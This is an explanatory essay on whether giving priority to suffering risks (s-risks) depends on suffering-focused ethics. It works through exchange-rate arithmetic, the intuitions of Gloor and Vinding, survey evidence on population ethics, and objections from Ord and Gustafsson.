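# Does giving priority to s-risks depend on suffering-focused ethics?

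## What are s-risks, and where do values enter the case for putting them first?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor give this definition in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that focuses mainly on s-risks. By "significant" they mean significant relative to all the future suffering that we should expect and that our actions could influence. Most people who put s-risks first among the problems of the long-term future hold that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Whether they need that belief to justify that priority is a question of moral philosophy, though much of the answer depends on facts and probabilities.

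Some writers prefer an absolute standard. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, quotes Tobias Baumann's definition of an s-risk as involving severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". For most purposes the choice makes no difference, but it would if we already expected immense suffering on many planets. An event that caused a thousand times as much suffering as Earth's whole history might then be negligible by Althaus and Gloor's measure but still an s-risk by Baumann's.

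An extinction risk is a risk that humanity, and whatever would descend from it, will cease to exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known term, existential risk, covers both extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of potential. Althaus and Gloor object that this term groups an empty universe with one full of misery. On many moral views, the empty universe is much better. They compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A few tickets are utopias, others mix vast happiness with some serious suffering, and the bad ones contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Work on s-risks tries to remove the worst tickets from the draw.

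In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), DiGiovanni describes three ways suffering on that scale might come about. It could be a side effect of what powerful agents want, as suffering on factory farms is a side effect of the demand for cheap meat. An AI system with vast resources and no concern for suffering might similarly run huge numbers of suffering digital minds, as workers or inside simulations, though philosophers dispute whether digital minds can suffer at all. The suffering could also be deliberate, inflicted by a sadistic or vengeful ruler or by AI systems that carry out threats against one another. Or it could occur without any agent causing it, for example if animals on other planets starve and get sick as wild animals do on Earth.

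Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Most of these views also value other things, but on the strictest, negative utilitarianism, only reducing suffering (or extreme suffering) counts. On a symmetric view, such as classical utilitarianism, equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out. Many views can be placed on a single scale by their exchange rate, k, which is the amount of happiness that makes up for one unit of suffering. A symmetric view has k = 1, and a suffering-focused view has a higher k. A view that gives suffering lexical priority has no k, because no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. Since the scale has no natural unit, DiGiovanni defines the milder suffering-focused views by comparison. If one person would accept an extra case of kidney stones in the world in exchange for a thousand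 extra experiences of falling in love, and another would refuse, the second person's ethics is more suffering-focused.

The Asymmetry is the claim that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy life is at best neutral. It does not fit on the scale because it concerns only new lives. Someone can accept it and still weigh happiness and suffering equally among people who already exist.

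### Three premises

The case for putting s-risks first has usually rested on three premises. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, set them out in much the form that DiGiovanni later gave them:

1. We should choose mainly by the effects of our actions on the long-term future, because most of the beings we could affect will live then and because we can predictably do them some good. This is longtermism.
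2. Reducing intense suffering is a fundamental moral responsibility, and belongs among the top priorities of anyone who works on the long-term future.
3. The most effective way to reduce long-term suffering is to steer away from the worst plausible outcomes.

Suffering-focused values supply only the premise about intense suffering. A strict negative utilitarian who doubts that anyone can steer the far future will give her money to campaigns against factory farming, or to pain relief for people who are ill now. Another might accept longtermism but think the worst futures too improbable to prioritize. He would work toward abolishing the ordinary sources of suffering, a project that the philosopher David Pearce has championed. Both remain fully committed to reducing suffering, but neither has a reason to put s-risks first.

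The premise about intense suffering is also partly factual. Baumann divides it into a moral question, how much weight suffering deserves, and a factual one, how effectively we can reduce suffering compared with how readily we can achieve other good things. The factual question matters to everyone except people who think no amount of other good can outweigh severe suffering, and a pessimistic enough answer to it could lead someone with no special concern for suffering to the same priority. Baumann notes that the Asymmetry, together with longtermism, could also lead to a focus on s-risks. This route doesn't require a high value of k.

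A well-known objection to longtermism is that nobody can foresee what an action will do over thousands or millions of years. DiGiovanni answered in 2023 that we may only need to foresee which lasting conditions the world is about to lock in, but has since pressed the objection much harder. Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, replies that even if consequences are very hard to judge, not every judgement about them is unreasonable. If the objection succeeds, it also defeats the case for long-term work against extinction, so it doesn't help us choose between that work and reducing s-risks.

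Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018) illustrates the worst-case premise with an example. Suppose that in 10% of possible futures, things go on indefinitely as they are today, with suffering confined to one planet. In another 10%, a civilisation from Earth settles space and things go very wrong, leading to suffering on a cosmic scale with little or no happiness. An altruist can either turn all the ordinary futures into paradises free of suffering or make the astronomically bad futures slightly less likely.

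Let an ordinary future contain b units of suffering and a bad one B units. Perfecting all the ordinary futures prevents 0.10 × b in expectation. Lowering the chance of the bad futures from 10% to 9% prevents 0.01 × B if suffering-free futures replace them, which is more if B exceeds 10b. If ordinary futures replace them, it prevents 0.01 × (B − b), and the threshold rises to 11b. Gloor gives no threshold and hardly needs one, since he has an astronomical gap in mind. If B is a million times b, lowering the chance of the bad futures by one percentage point prevents about 100,000 times as much suffering as perfecting all the ordinary ones.

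The 10% is a stipulation, though, and Gloor himself thinks that futures as bad as the one he describes are very rare. The example also ignores how hard each result is to achieve, and cutting the chance of a cosmic catastrophe by a percentage point might be far harder than creating a paradise on one planet. Baumann sees a fine line between taking expected values seriously and letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide everything, and settles for a moderate focus on worst cases. DiGiovanni adds the condition that much of the expected suffering must come from a fairly small set of causes that people now alive can influence, because there would be no event to avert if it came from thousands of unrelated causes.

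### The exchange-rate rule

Gloor's example counts suffering and nothing else. A symmetric utilitarian will want to know how much happiness each future holds as well. Write H for the happiness in a future and S for the suffering. Then

value = H − k × S

and a future that contains any suffering is worth having only if H/S is greater than k. Since nobody knows which future will come, H and S have to be expected amounts: averages over the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Althaus and Gloor apply the rule to extinction. Preventing it does good, by a person's own lights, only if the ratio of happiness to suffering that she expects is higher than her exchange rate.

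Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, turned the rule into a comparison of two ratios. The normative ratio (k) is how many units of happiness it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering, and the expected ratio (H/S) is how many units of happiness someone expects the future to contain for each unit of suffering. If someone's expected ratio is 1,000 and their k is 100, the future has a net value of 900 for each unit of suffering in it. If k were 10,000, the same forecast would give minus 9,000. Two people with these different values of k could therefore disagree about whether the future should happen, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

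To estimate people's k, Althaus proposes asking them for the smallest X at which they would create a new world with 100 people in extreme suffering and X people in a utopia. An answer of one million implies a k of 10,000 utopian lives for each life of extreme suffering. He warns that answers will vary with the kind of suffering and the wording of the question. A person might demand many years of flourishing in return for one minute of torture, yet accept a week of depression in return for a single hour of flourishing. Most people probably have several values of k, so using a single one is a simplification.

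A future containing an s-risk can look very good even at a high exchange rate. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals, in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. If the unhappy suffer as intensely as the happy enjoy their lives, the ratio of happiness to suffering is 10³⁵/10²⁵ = 10¹⁰, and k must exceed ten billion before that future is bad on balance. At k = 1,000, the suffering would reduce the future's value by one ten-millionth. If the unhappy suffered a thousand times as intensely, the threshold would still be ten million. Yet 10²⁵ is more than a quadrillion times the number of people now alive, and Althaus and Gloor count the event that creates these unhappy individuals as an s-risk. Preventing it would make the future better at any exchange rate, including k = 1.

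Gloor describes a less extreme case, a vast population in which 99% are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. If the happiness and suffering are equally intense, their ratio is 99 to 1, so the future is just barely good at k = 98 and just barely bad at k = 100. It contains an s-risk either way, but people would disagree about the remedy. Nearly everyone would welcome a targeted fix that relieved the 1% and left the others as they were, but only people with strongly suffering-focused values would, on balance, welcome one that prevented the suffering by preventing the whole civilisation.

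Some philosophers would not do this calculation at all. Knutsson argues from the ethics of risk, which concerns when one may expose others to danger. He finds it especially wrong to subject people without their consent to a risk of extreme suffering for someone else's "pure benefit", meaning one that relieves nothing bad. It can be right to drive a little less carefully than usual to get a badly injured stranger to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians at some risk, but it is not right to drive that way to heighten somebody's pleasure. By this reasoning, the 10³⁵ happy lives do not on their own justify a risk of 10²⁵ miserable ones, whatever the value of k. The argument seems strongest against creating happy people for the sake of their happiness. It is weaker against protecting people who are already alive, because saving them from death is hardly a pure benefit.

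### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

Because the verdict depends on a forecast as well as on k, Gloor sorts moral views by what they recommend in practice. Given the facts, a downside-focused view mainly recommends preventing bad futures, while an upside-focused view mainly recommends securing very good ones. Someone with k = 1 who thought dystopias both likely and easy to avert would be downside-focused, whereas someone with k = 3 who thought them unlikely, and a huge flourishing civilisation achievable, would probably be upside-focused. Gloor even describes an upside-focused version of the view that only people who exist anyway matter. On this version, if those people could have immensely long and happy lives, securing those lives might take priority over guarding against bad outcomes.

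Gloor estimates that a view becomes downside-focused once it makes reducing extreme suffering 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best kind of happiness. At lower ratios, he thinks the priority is less clear and depends on further details of the view. His estimate depends on how he expects the future to go, so a reader much more hopeful or pessimistic than he is would have to adjust it.

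People arguing about s-risks often conflate three claims that need separate support: that s-risks are bad, that the future is bad on balance, and that work on s-risks is the best use of the next unit of effort. Anyone who gives weight to suffering will agree that s-risks are bad, but they can still think the future is well worth having, as the example of the future with 10³⁵ happy beings shows.

Whether s-risk work is the best use of effort is a separate question. Baumann objects to asking how much happiness and suffering the future contains, because that question makes preventing extinction look like the default. He argues that a classical utilitarian should instead compare how much suffering she could prevent with how much happiness she could create using the same additional resources. Althaus similarly cautions that the exchange-rate rule leaves out how tractable and how neglected each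 kind of work is.

Suppose a surviving civilisation would hold 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, so that at k = 1 it is worth 99. A grant for work against extinction raises the chance of survival by one in a million, a gain of 0.000099. The same grant, spent on s-risks, removes a thousandth of the suffering, a gain of nearly 0.001 if survival is likely anyway. S-risk work then does about ten times as much good, even though the future is overwhelmingly happy. If the two fractions were swapped, work against extinction would do roughly 99,000 times as much good as s-risk work. Pessimism about the future would not settle the priority either, because someone convinced that the future will be terrible, and that nothing we do now can change the odds, would do better to relieve suffering today.

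## What are Gloor's reasons for giving suffering priority?

In *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016; last updated 2019), Gloor offers four moral intuitions, some of them overlapping, rather than a finished theory. He treats an intuition as a fixed point that a moral theory has to fit, not just a gut feeling. He doesn't expect every reader to share all four, but thinks any one of them can justify making suffering a moral priority, so an objection to one doesn't undermine the other three. However, the four support quite different views, and they don't all bear on s-risks in the same way.

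### Making people happy, not making happy people

Gloor imagines two planets, one with 1,000 miserable inhabitants and one that is empty. A traveller with time to visit only one can either give the 1,000 the means to live happily or create 1,000,000 happy beings on the empty planet. Many people would go to the inhabited planet. Yet most would rather let 1,000 happy beings become miserable than keep them happy if that meant creating 1,000,000 new miserable ones. Gloor concludes that we care equally about the suffering of actual and possible beings, but care more about the happiness of actual ones. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

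A very high exchange rate could also explain the choice of planet. Suppose each happy life contains one unit of happiness, each miserable life contains one unit of suffering, and removing a unit of suffering is worth k units of happiness. Helping the 1,000 removes 1,000 units of suffering and adds 1,000 of happiness, which is worth 1,000 × (k + 1). The new lives are worth 1,000,000, so helping is better only if k is above 999. Someone with a k of 3 who still chooses the inhabited planet must be discounting the happiness of new beings, which is the Asymmetry or a weaker version of it.

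Christoph Fehige applies the same idea to preferences. On his view, antifrustrationism, a frustrated preference is bad, but creating a preference and then satisfying it achieves nothing. Peter Singer once compared preferences to debts, which are good to clear but which there is little point in taking on just to pay off. He has since moved to a view that counts total happiness.

Gloor concedes in the notes that treating happy lives as neutral leads to paradoxes. If creating a very happy child is exactly as good as creating nobody, and so is creating a fairly happy child, then the two must be equally good. But if a couple could have either child, having the very happy one seems clearly better. Antifrustrationism avoids this paradox, because the fairly happy child will presumably have more frustrated preferences. But it also implies that any life with a single unfulfilled wish would have been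 better not started, apart from its effects on others. A more moderate solution is to say only that creating happy beings is less pressing than helping existing ones, which is how Gloor first states the intuition. A view that gives new happiness reduced weight can rank the happier child higher, but it might also allow enough happy lives to make up for some miserable ones.

In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill objects that any argument that creating a life of suffering is bad would also support the claim that creating a flourishing one is good. Magnus Vinding replies in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* (2022) that suffering is a problem for the one who suffers, whereas if a happy life never begins, nobody misses out on its happiness. This reply shows that MacAskill's "any argument" is too strong, but it won't persuade someone who thinks happiness improves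 the world whether or not anyone would have missed it.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Vinding's critique, argued that impartial benevolence should extend to beings who would be passionately glad to exist. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, replied that failing to create such a being is at most mildly unfortunate, while creating one who desperately wishes not to exist is horrifying. At this point, both sides are mostly restating their intuitions.

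### Torture-level suffering

In the next thought experiment, a person can either die painlessly now or endure a week of the worst possible torture, followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual world and then a painless death. The virtual world removes other reasons for enduring the torture, such as returning to one's family or finishing one's work. If someone chooses to die now, Gloor infers that for this person even much larger amounts of happiness cannot counterbalance torture.

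Someone who refuses the offer judges that a week of torture outweighs forty years, or about 2,090 weeks, of bliss. That is compatible with a large but finite k. Lexical priority requires refusing any length of bliss. In a small online survey by Tomasik, which Vinding cites, about 45% of 99 people said no number of added happy years would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering.

Gloor admits that others would take the bargain, but replies that a trade-off someone accepts within their own life may not be one they should impose between different beings. He describes a person at the beach who walks barefoot over hot sand for the pleasure of a swim and finds it worth the pain. He then imagines the same person controlling a supercomputer that can produce conscious experiences. The computer could run painful hot-sand moments on 10% of its capacity and happy swimming moments on the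 other 90%, with no memory or anticipation linking them. Gloor finds it much less obvious that this package is worth running. The bather had a craving to satisfy, and perhaps a taste for adventure, but neither reason applies to the disconnected moments.

But the example involves hot sand, not torture. If it works, it counts against letting one person's pleasure make up for even minor pain in someone else, which is a much broader claim than that extreme suffering has special status. Some evidence also suggests that people don't draw Gloor's distinction. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans what percentage of happiness, as opposed to suffering, would make a world better than nothing. The average answer was 76% when different people had the happiness and the suffering, and 75% when everyone's life contained both. The participants were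 judging a world from outside, not choosing for themselves, so the result doesn't refute Gloor.

Shulman gives more weight to choices that people make about their own lives after long experience, such as returning to jobs that often injure them. Tomasik's counterexample is an athlete who, after an accident, is in such agony that he wishes he had never been born. Months later the memory has faded and he takes up the sport again. His return shows how a brain adds up past experiences, but not that the later fun compensates him for the agony. Gloor similarly argues that a person being tortured would reject torture in exchange for later years of bliss, but might endorse the bargain after those years. He finds no neutral moment from which to judge, which is equally a reason to distrust people who accept the bargain and people who refuse it. Gloor sides with the person during the torture, who receives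 no compensation at that moment and wants the suffering to stop whatever else happens.

### Happiness as the absence of suffering

According to tranquilism, a state of mind is perfect if it contains no craving, meaning no conscious wish for the present experience to be different. On this view, pleasure is valuable because it drowns out cravings, but deep meditation or absorption in a task can be just as good. The idea has roots in Buddhism and Epicurus.

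Gloor gives the example of 1,000 monks who are meditating, perfectly content, in a temple that will collapse and kill them in ten minutes. Nobody can save them, but pressing a button would release a gas that gives them extreme euphoria until they die. Gloor expects readers to be roughly indifferent to pressing it, and doubts that doing so could ever take precedence over relieving even mild suffering elsewhere. By contrast, nobody is indifferent to whether 1,000 people go from mild pain to agony.

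The indifference might come from status quo bias, a preference for things as they are. If the monks were already euphoric, sending them back to meditation might seem like a loss. Gloor grants that this version makes the lack of euphoria seem worse, but insists that the monks would still be perfectly fine. This is only a partial reply, because a critic can agree that the monks would have nothing to complain about and still think their last ten minutes would have been better with the euphoria.

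The contrast with agony has another weakness. Someone who accepts k = 1 can explain it by saying that agony is far more intense than euphoria, so going from mild pain to agony is a larger change. The example would then be evidence about human experience, but no reason to weigh equally intense happiness and suffering differently.

Gloor also argues that a world of constant contentment, with no love affairs or triumphs, looks poor only from outside, to people whose goals it would not fulfil. Its inhabitants would never be bored or long for anything. But he agrees that goals may matter morally too, and leaves open how to combine them with the quality of experience. A tranquilist who thinks goals matter can value happiness for people who want it.

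### Diminishing returns

Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Gloor's version begins with ten billion maximally happy people who never suffer. We could multiply their number by a billion, but everyone would then have a lot of mild suffering, a fair amount of moderate suffering and some moments of strong suffering, though they would still consider their lives worth living. He thinks most people would keep the smaller civilisation. Yet many would welcome doubling it if life stayed perfect. He infers that they value additional happy lives, but less and less as the population grows. Additional miserable lives seem just as bad however many there are already.

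Gloor gives no formula, but a simple one shows what such a view implies. Let M be the most that all the happiness in the world could ever be worth, and let

value = M × H / (H + M) − S

When H is small, a unit of happiness makes up for nearly one unit of suffering. When H reaches 9M, an extra unit of happiness is worth a hundredth as much, so k for additional happiness is 100. When H reaches 99M, k is 10,000. If S exceeds M, no amount of happiness can make the world good on balance. The view therefore gives suffering more priority as the population grows, from almost none in a village to overwhelming priority across a galaxy.

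One objection is that nothing seems to determine M or the shape of the curve. Gloor admits that such functions tend to look arbitrary, but replies that human values may be too complicated for a neat theory. He also notices a more specific problem. At H = 99M, someone with 1,000 units of happiness and one unit of suffering would add about 0.1 to the formula and subtract 1, so the formula implies that creating this very fortunate person would make the world worse. Gloor answers that only extreme suffering, or suffering in lives not worth living, keeps its full weight. The formula also wouldn't avoid Parfit's original conclusion if the lives in the larger population contained no suffering, since a larger total of happiness would still count for slightly more.

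A result in Tarsney and Thomas's *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2022) might seem to threaten any view of this kind. They study views on which a world's value is not simply the sum of separate contributions from each life. Some of these views multiply a population's average welfare by a factor that rises with the population's size toward a ceiling. Tarsney and Thomas prove that if a large enough population exists whatever we do, these views rank our options as an additive view would. Each new life then counts for its welfare minus the average welfare of that background population, and additional lives no longer count for less as their number grows. The background population may well be large. On conservative assumptions, they estimate that about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out.

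Their theorem doesn't cover Gloor's view, because their formulas limit the importance of numbers in both happy and unhappy populations, whereas Gloor limits only the value of happiness. Similar reasoning applies to the formula above but leads to a different conclusion. If the background already contains far more happiness than M, further happiness is worth almost nothing while suffering keeps its full weight, so the view ranks options much as negative utilitarianism would. This makes the charge of arbitrariness harder to answer, because the value of new happy lives on Earth would depend on how many happy beings live in galaxies we can never reach. A defender could ignore everyone we can't affect, but Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better.

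### How many people share these intuitions?

Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments, with 5,776 participants in all, that provide the best evidence on how widely people share these intuitions. In one that bears directly on diminishing returns, they asked 789 Americans to compare civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size. One group considered happy civilisations and the other unhappy ones. The researchers told participants that each civilisation had several Earth-like planets and no overcrowding or shortages. Afterwards both groups compared civilisations whose inhabitants had exactly neutral lives. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) through 4 (no preference) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger).

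| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |

As the numbers rose, participants lost interest in adding happy people and eventually slightly preferred fewer, while their preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger. The researchers call this asymmetric scope sensitivity. The median ideal size was 1.5 million for a happy civilisation and 100 for an unhappy one, and the researchers could not explain why the second figure wasn't zero.

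The ratings for neutral lives suggest that part of the pattern is a dislike of huge populations of any kind. Subtracting these ratings from the others is a crude way to correct for this. After the correction, the preference for more happy people falls from 0.47 points to 0.23 as populations get larger, and the preference for fewer unhappy people falls from 1.61 to 1.16. The asymmetry remains at every size, but the aversion to unhappy populations no longer grows with their size.

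Vinding puts more weight on that growth. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, he argues that the asymmetry would probably hold, and might widen, at astronomical scales, so governments representing their citizens would prioritize preventing the worst futures over creating vast happy ones. He acknowledges that the study did not test populations that large. He also cites a pilot study in which the same researchers asked 172 people how many generally happy people a new world would need, alongside 10 people who generally suffer, before they would push a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000, a ratio of 100 to 1, which is the lower end of the range in which Gloor expects a view to become downside-focused.

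Other ways of asking gave much lower ratios. Caviola and colleagues asked how many people feeling as if in love there must be for each person feeling as if under torture to make a world better than nothing, and the answer was about 3 to 1. When the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, the ratio was about 1.6 to 1, and the most common answer was 51% happy people. Answers to the button question may partly reflect reluctance to cause harm. In other preliminary studies, participants also wanted more happiness when deciding whether to create a population than when only judging its value.

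The evidence on the Asymmetry is just as inconsistent. Participants in two of the main experiments thought that adding one happy person improved a world about as much as adding one unhappy person worsened it, which contradicts Narveson's slogan. But in a 101-person pilot that Althaus described in a comment on Vinding's critique, participants rated creating a happy person 4.4 on a seven-point scale, barely above neutral, and creating an unhappy person 1.4. Althaus suspects that the difference came from the pilot's wording, which involved a magical machine, and he warns against drawing strong inferences from any single study.

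Stijn Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, also noticed that some of the results seem contradictory, and he suspects the question's wording too. People asked when a world becomes "overall positive" may want a comfortable margin of happiness. If asked instead when it becomes "overall negative", they might want an equally large margin of suffering. David Reinstein, who published Bruers's remarks for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, looked for later studies that would settle such doubts and found none.

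Even if people's answers were steady, they would not show which view is right. Another of the experiments compared a world of 1,000 people in the worst imaginable suffering with a world that had 1,000 more people in nearly as bad a state. Participants tended to prefer the larger world, apparently because its average was better. Hardly any philosopher would accept that preference, however they weigh happiness against suffering.

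### From the intuitions to s-risks

The torture intuition gives a finite k for people who would accept torture in exchange for a long enough paradise, and lexical priority for people who would refuse however long the paradise lasted. In both cases it covers only extreme suffering, and the same people could weigh headaches and pleasant afternoons equally. Strict tranquilism has no k, because it gives happiness no value beyond the suffering it displaces. If happiness has diminishing returns, k starts near 1 and rises with the amount of happiness in the world.

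Almost everyone in the far future has yet to be born, so the Asymmetry, much like tranquilism, implies that happy lives there add nothing to the future's value. None of the four intuitions is enough to give s-risks priority without the premises about the long-term future and the worst outcomes. The torture intuition also applies only to s-risks that involve torture, and a galaxy of mildly unhappy beings could be an s-risk without any. The intuition about diminishing returns comes closest to supporting a specific focus on s-risks, because it implies that suffering outweighs happiness most heavily at the scale where s-risks occur.

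## How does Vinding argue that extreme suffering comes first, and do the objections succeed?

Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, defends a broad claim and a stronger one. The broad claim is that reducing suffering deserves foremost priority in practice, ahead of making untroubled people happier. Vinding thinks even a classical utilitarian could accept this if she believed that suffering can be much more intense than happiness, or that it is much easier to bring about. The stronger claim is that preventing extreme suffering matters more than anything else. The stronger claim implies the broad one but not the reverse, so an objection could refute the stronger claim without refuting the broad one.

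### Three arguments

Suppose that torturing one person on television would delight billions of viewers. Vinding thinks no audience could be large enough to make the broadcast right, as some audience would be if enough happiness could always make up for suffering. A critic might say that we are reacting to the cruelty of the act, so Vinding considers a case that is just as cruel, in which someone tortures the victim to save a crowd from worse torture. That seems far easier to justify. He concludes that it is wrong to create happiness for some when doing so makes others suffer. Parfit's compensation principle, that benefits to one person cannot compensate for another person's burdens, supports him. But Vinding notes that Parfit also thought good lives could make up for some bad ones, and never explained how both could be true.

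Another of Vinding's examples is Omelas, the city in Ursula K. Le Guin's 1973 story whose people flourish on condition that one child lives in squalor in a basement. A few citizens leave because they find this intolerable. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, points out that leaving doesn't help the child. He thinks we sympathise with them because they refuse to take part in a wrong, so we can't infer from our sympathy whether the city's happiness outweighs the child's misery. He then imagines the child in a far-off country, where her suffering does nothing for Omelas but rescuing her would destroy it. He no longer feels that her rescue must come first. Jamie Mayerfeld, whose work on suffering Vinding often draws on, says his intuition survives a similar change. Mogensen's version is closer to the choice about s-risks, because the issue there is how much happiness we should give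 up to prevent suffering, and hardly anyone proposes torturing some people to make others happy.

Gloor sided with the person being tortured over the same person years later. Vinding turns that choice into a general rule, which he calls the principle of sympathy for intense suffering:

1. Some suffering is so bad that the sufferer cannot consent to it however hard she tries, and judges, at least for a moment, that no good could make up for it.
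2. Someone else, or the same person at another time, might judge that some happiness does make up for it. Common sense has no way to settle the conflict.
3. When such judgements conflict, we should side with whoever is worst off.
4. So preventing this kind of suffering should come before everything else.

Vinding relies mainly on the testimony of Dax Cowart, a pilot who was severely burned in a gas explosion in 1973. Doctors treated him for 14 months against his will. He later earned a law degree, married and described his life as happy, but he still wished he had died instead of being treated. His testimony shows that a person can still hold a judgement made in agony after years of good life. But other people are glad to have survived terrible pain, and the third premise requires us to set their judgement aside. Many people would also give extra weight to the worst off without giving them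 a veto.

Vinding also argues that the priority of extreme suffering is a moral fact. His first premise is that suffering is bad in itself, and that anyone who experiences it feels directly that it ought not to be happening. He extends this to other people's suffering by noting that someone who acts to end their own pain can help only their later self, and he sees no good reason why that later self should matter more than a stranger. His second premise is that nothing else matters as much as extreme suffering. To support it, he imagines the greatest scientists in history making discoveries with no practical use, while a person in the next room burns for as long as the scientists keep working. He thinks we should clearly stop the scientists at once.

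A symmetric utilitarian can accept the first premise, so the argument depends on the second. Vinding admits that this premise is harder to establish and thinks only direct experience could confirm it. But experiencing agony can show how bad it is without showing that no amount of happiness could be equally good.

### From extreme suffering to s-risks

Vinding arrives at s-risks by asking where most extreme suffering could occur. He thinks space could hold more than ten million times as much suffering as Earth ever will. Humanity could cause suffering on that scale just by settling space widely and caring too little about the beings who live there. Given factory farming, he considers such neglect quite possible. He claims only that this outcome has a non-negligible probability, not that it is the most likely one.

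He then imagines a future with 10³² people, of whom 99.999999% are extremely happy. The remaining one in a hundred million spend their whole lives in extreme suffering. They number 10²⁴, more than 100 trillion times the number of people alive today. If each of them suffers as intensely as each happy person enjoys life, the ratio of happiness to suffering is about 10⁸ to 1.

The future is therefore good on balance for anyone whose k is below 100 million. Someone with a k of one million demands a million blissful lives for every life of agony. For her the suffering counts as 10⁶ × 10²⁴ = 10³⁰, which reduces the future's value by only 1%. At a k of one billion, the same future is worth about minus 9 × 10³². Under lexical priority, the future is bad on balance whatever the ratio, and it would still be bad with 10¹⁰⁰ happy people and one person in agony.

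Vinding calls this the astronomical atrocity problem. It should trouble people who assume that a very high k will keep them from accepting atrocities, because it won't in a large enough population. He also describes an intermediate view, similar to Mayerfeld's, on which happiness can make up for only a limited total amount of suffering. If the limit were the lifelong agony of 10²⁰ people, this future would contain ten thousand times that much suffering, though no disaster on Earth would come near the limit.

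A targeted fix would be good on all these views, but under lexical priority it would also be right to give up everyone else's happiness to spare one person a life of agony.

### Is the priority too strong?

The philosopher Toby Ord objects to this kind of implication in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). He imagines a utopia whose people are about to lose almost all their joy, keeping only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. If only suffering counts, this loss doesn't matter. If happiness counts but any suffering outranks it, we should inflict the loss on everyone to spare one of them the prick of a rose thorn. Vinding's stronger claim avoids both results, since it allows other things to have value and gives top priority only to unbearable suffering. He is more vulnerable to Ord's objection when he argues against creating happiness if doing so causes suffering, because he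 doubts that we may impose even a pinprick that makes someone feel bad overall.

Ord's main argument is that suffering-focused views can make everyone worse off. People strain at the gym, or go hungry to see the end of a film, and their lives are better for it. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, measured by how much each affects their well-being. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness (k = 10), the exchange is worth 10 − 50 = −40, so on this view we would have to stop people from doing what is good for them.

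A defender could instead measure happiness and suffering by their felt intensity, and say that a unit of suffering harms people more than a unit of happiness benefits them. The exchange would then be bad for those people too. Ord doubts that happiness and suffering share such a natural unit. Vinding also doubts it, but a symmetric view that compares equal intensities depends on such a unit just as much.

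Vinding's principle allows the discomfort of the gym or the film, because people can consent to it. The principle is harder to accept for more serious trade-offs. If someone goes through an hour of unbearable pain to gain decades of good life, and is always glad they did, the principle implies that the trade-off made things worse, unless those decades also prevented enough extreme suffering. Vinding says that readers can limit the principle to trade-offs between different people, which would avoid this result.

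Ord has no objection to classical utilitarians who often focus on suffering because relieving it is more effective than promoting happiness, and he thinks almost all of them would agree. That is close to Vinding's broad claim, so the two may differ less on practical priorities than in theory.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, looks for counterexamples to negative utilitarianism that don't also count against classical utilitarianism. His main example is a choice between giving everyone a century of bliss followed by a pinprick, and giving one person a century of torture while everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If the torture is as bad as T pinpricks, a negative utilitarian who adds up all pain must choose the torture once there are more than T people, even though everyone would presumably prefer the bliss.

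In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Vinding answers that a view giving lexical priority to extreme suffering avoids this result, because on that view no number of pinpricks can outweigh torture. He then raises a similar objection to classical utilitarianism, using a choice between two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a neutral century followed by one tiny pain. In the second, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else has 50 years of tiny pains, 50 years of equally intense tiny pleasures, and two more tiny pleasures at the end. If equally intense pains and pleasures cancel out, each of the others is three units better off in the second outcome. If the torture is as bad as T tiny pains, a classical utilitarian must choose the second outcome once there are more than about T/3 of these other people.

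Gustafsson had replied in a footnote that if the pleasures really are as intense as the pains, most people would be better off in the second case. Vinding objects that this assumes the symmetry in dispute and ignores the person being tortured. He is right on both counts, but the examples are not quite parallel. Gustafsson's negative utilitarian chooses an outcome that is worse for everyone, at least if bliss is good for people, whereas Vinding's classical utilitarian, by her own measure, makes one person suffer terribly so that many others can gain a little. This is a reason to doubt that tiny benefits can add up to justify torture, but it doesn't show that great happiness can never outweigh extreme suffering.

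### Where does suffering become unoutweighable?

Gustafsson has a different example for views that give lexical priority only to severe pain. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, after which one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. These views favour the century of pain.

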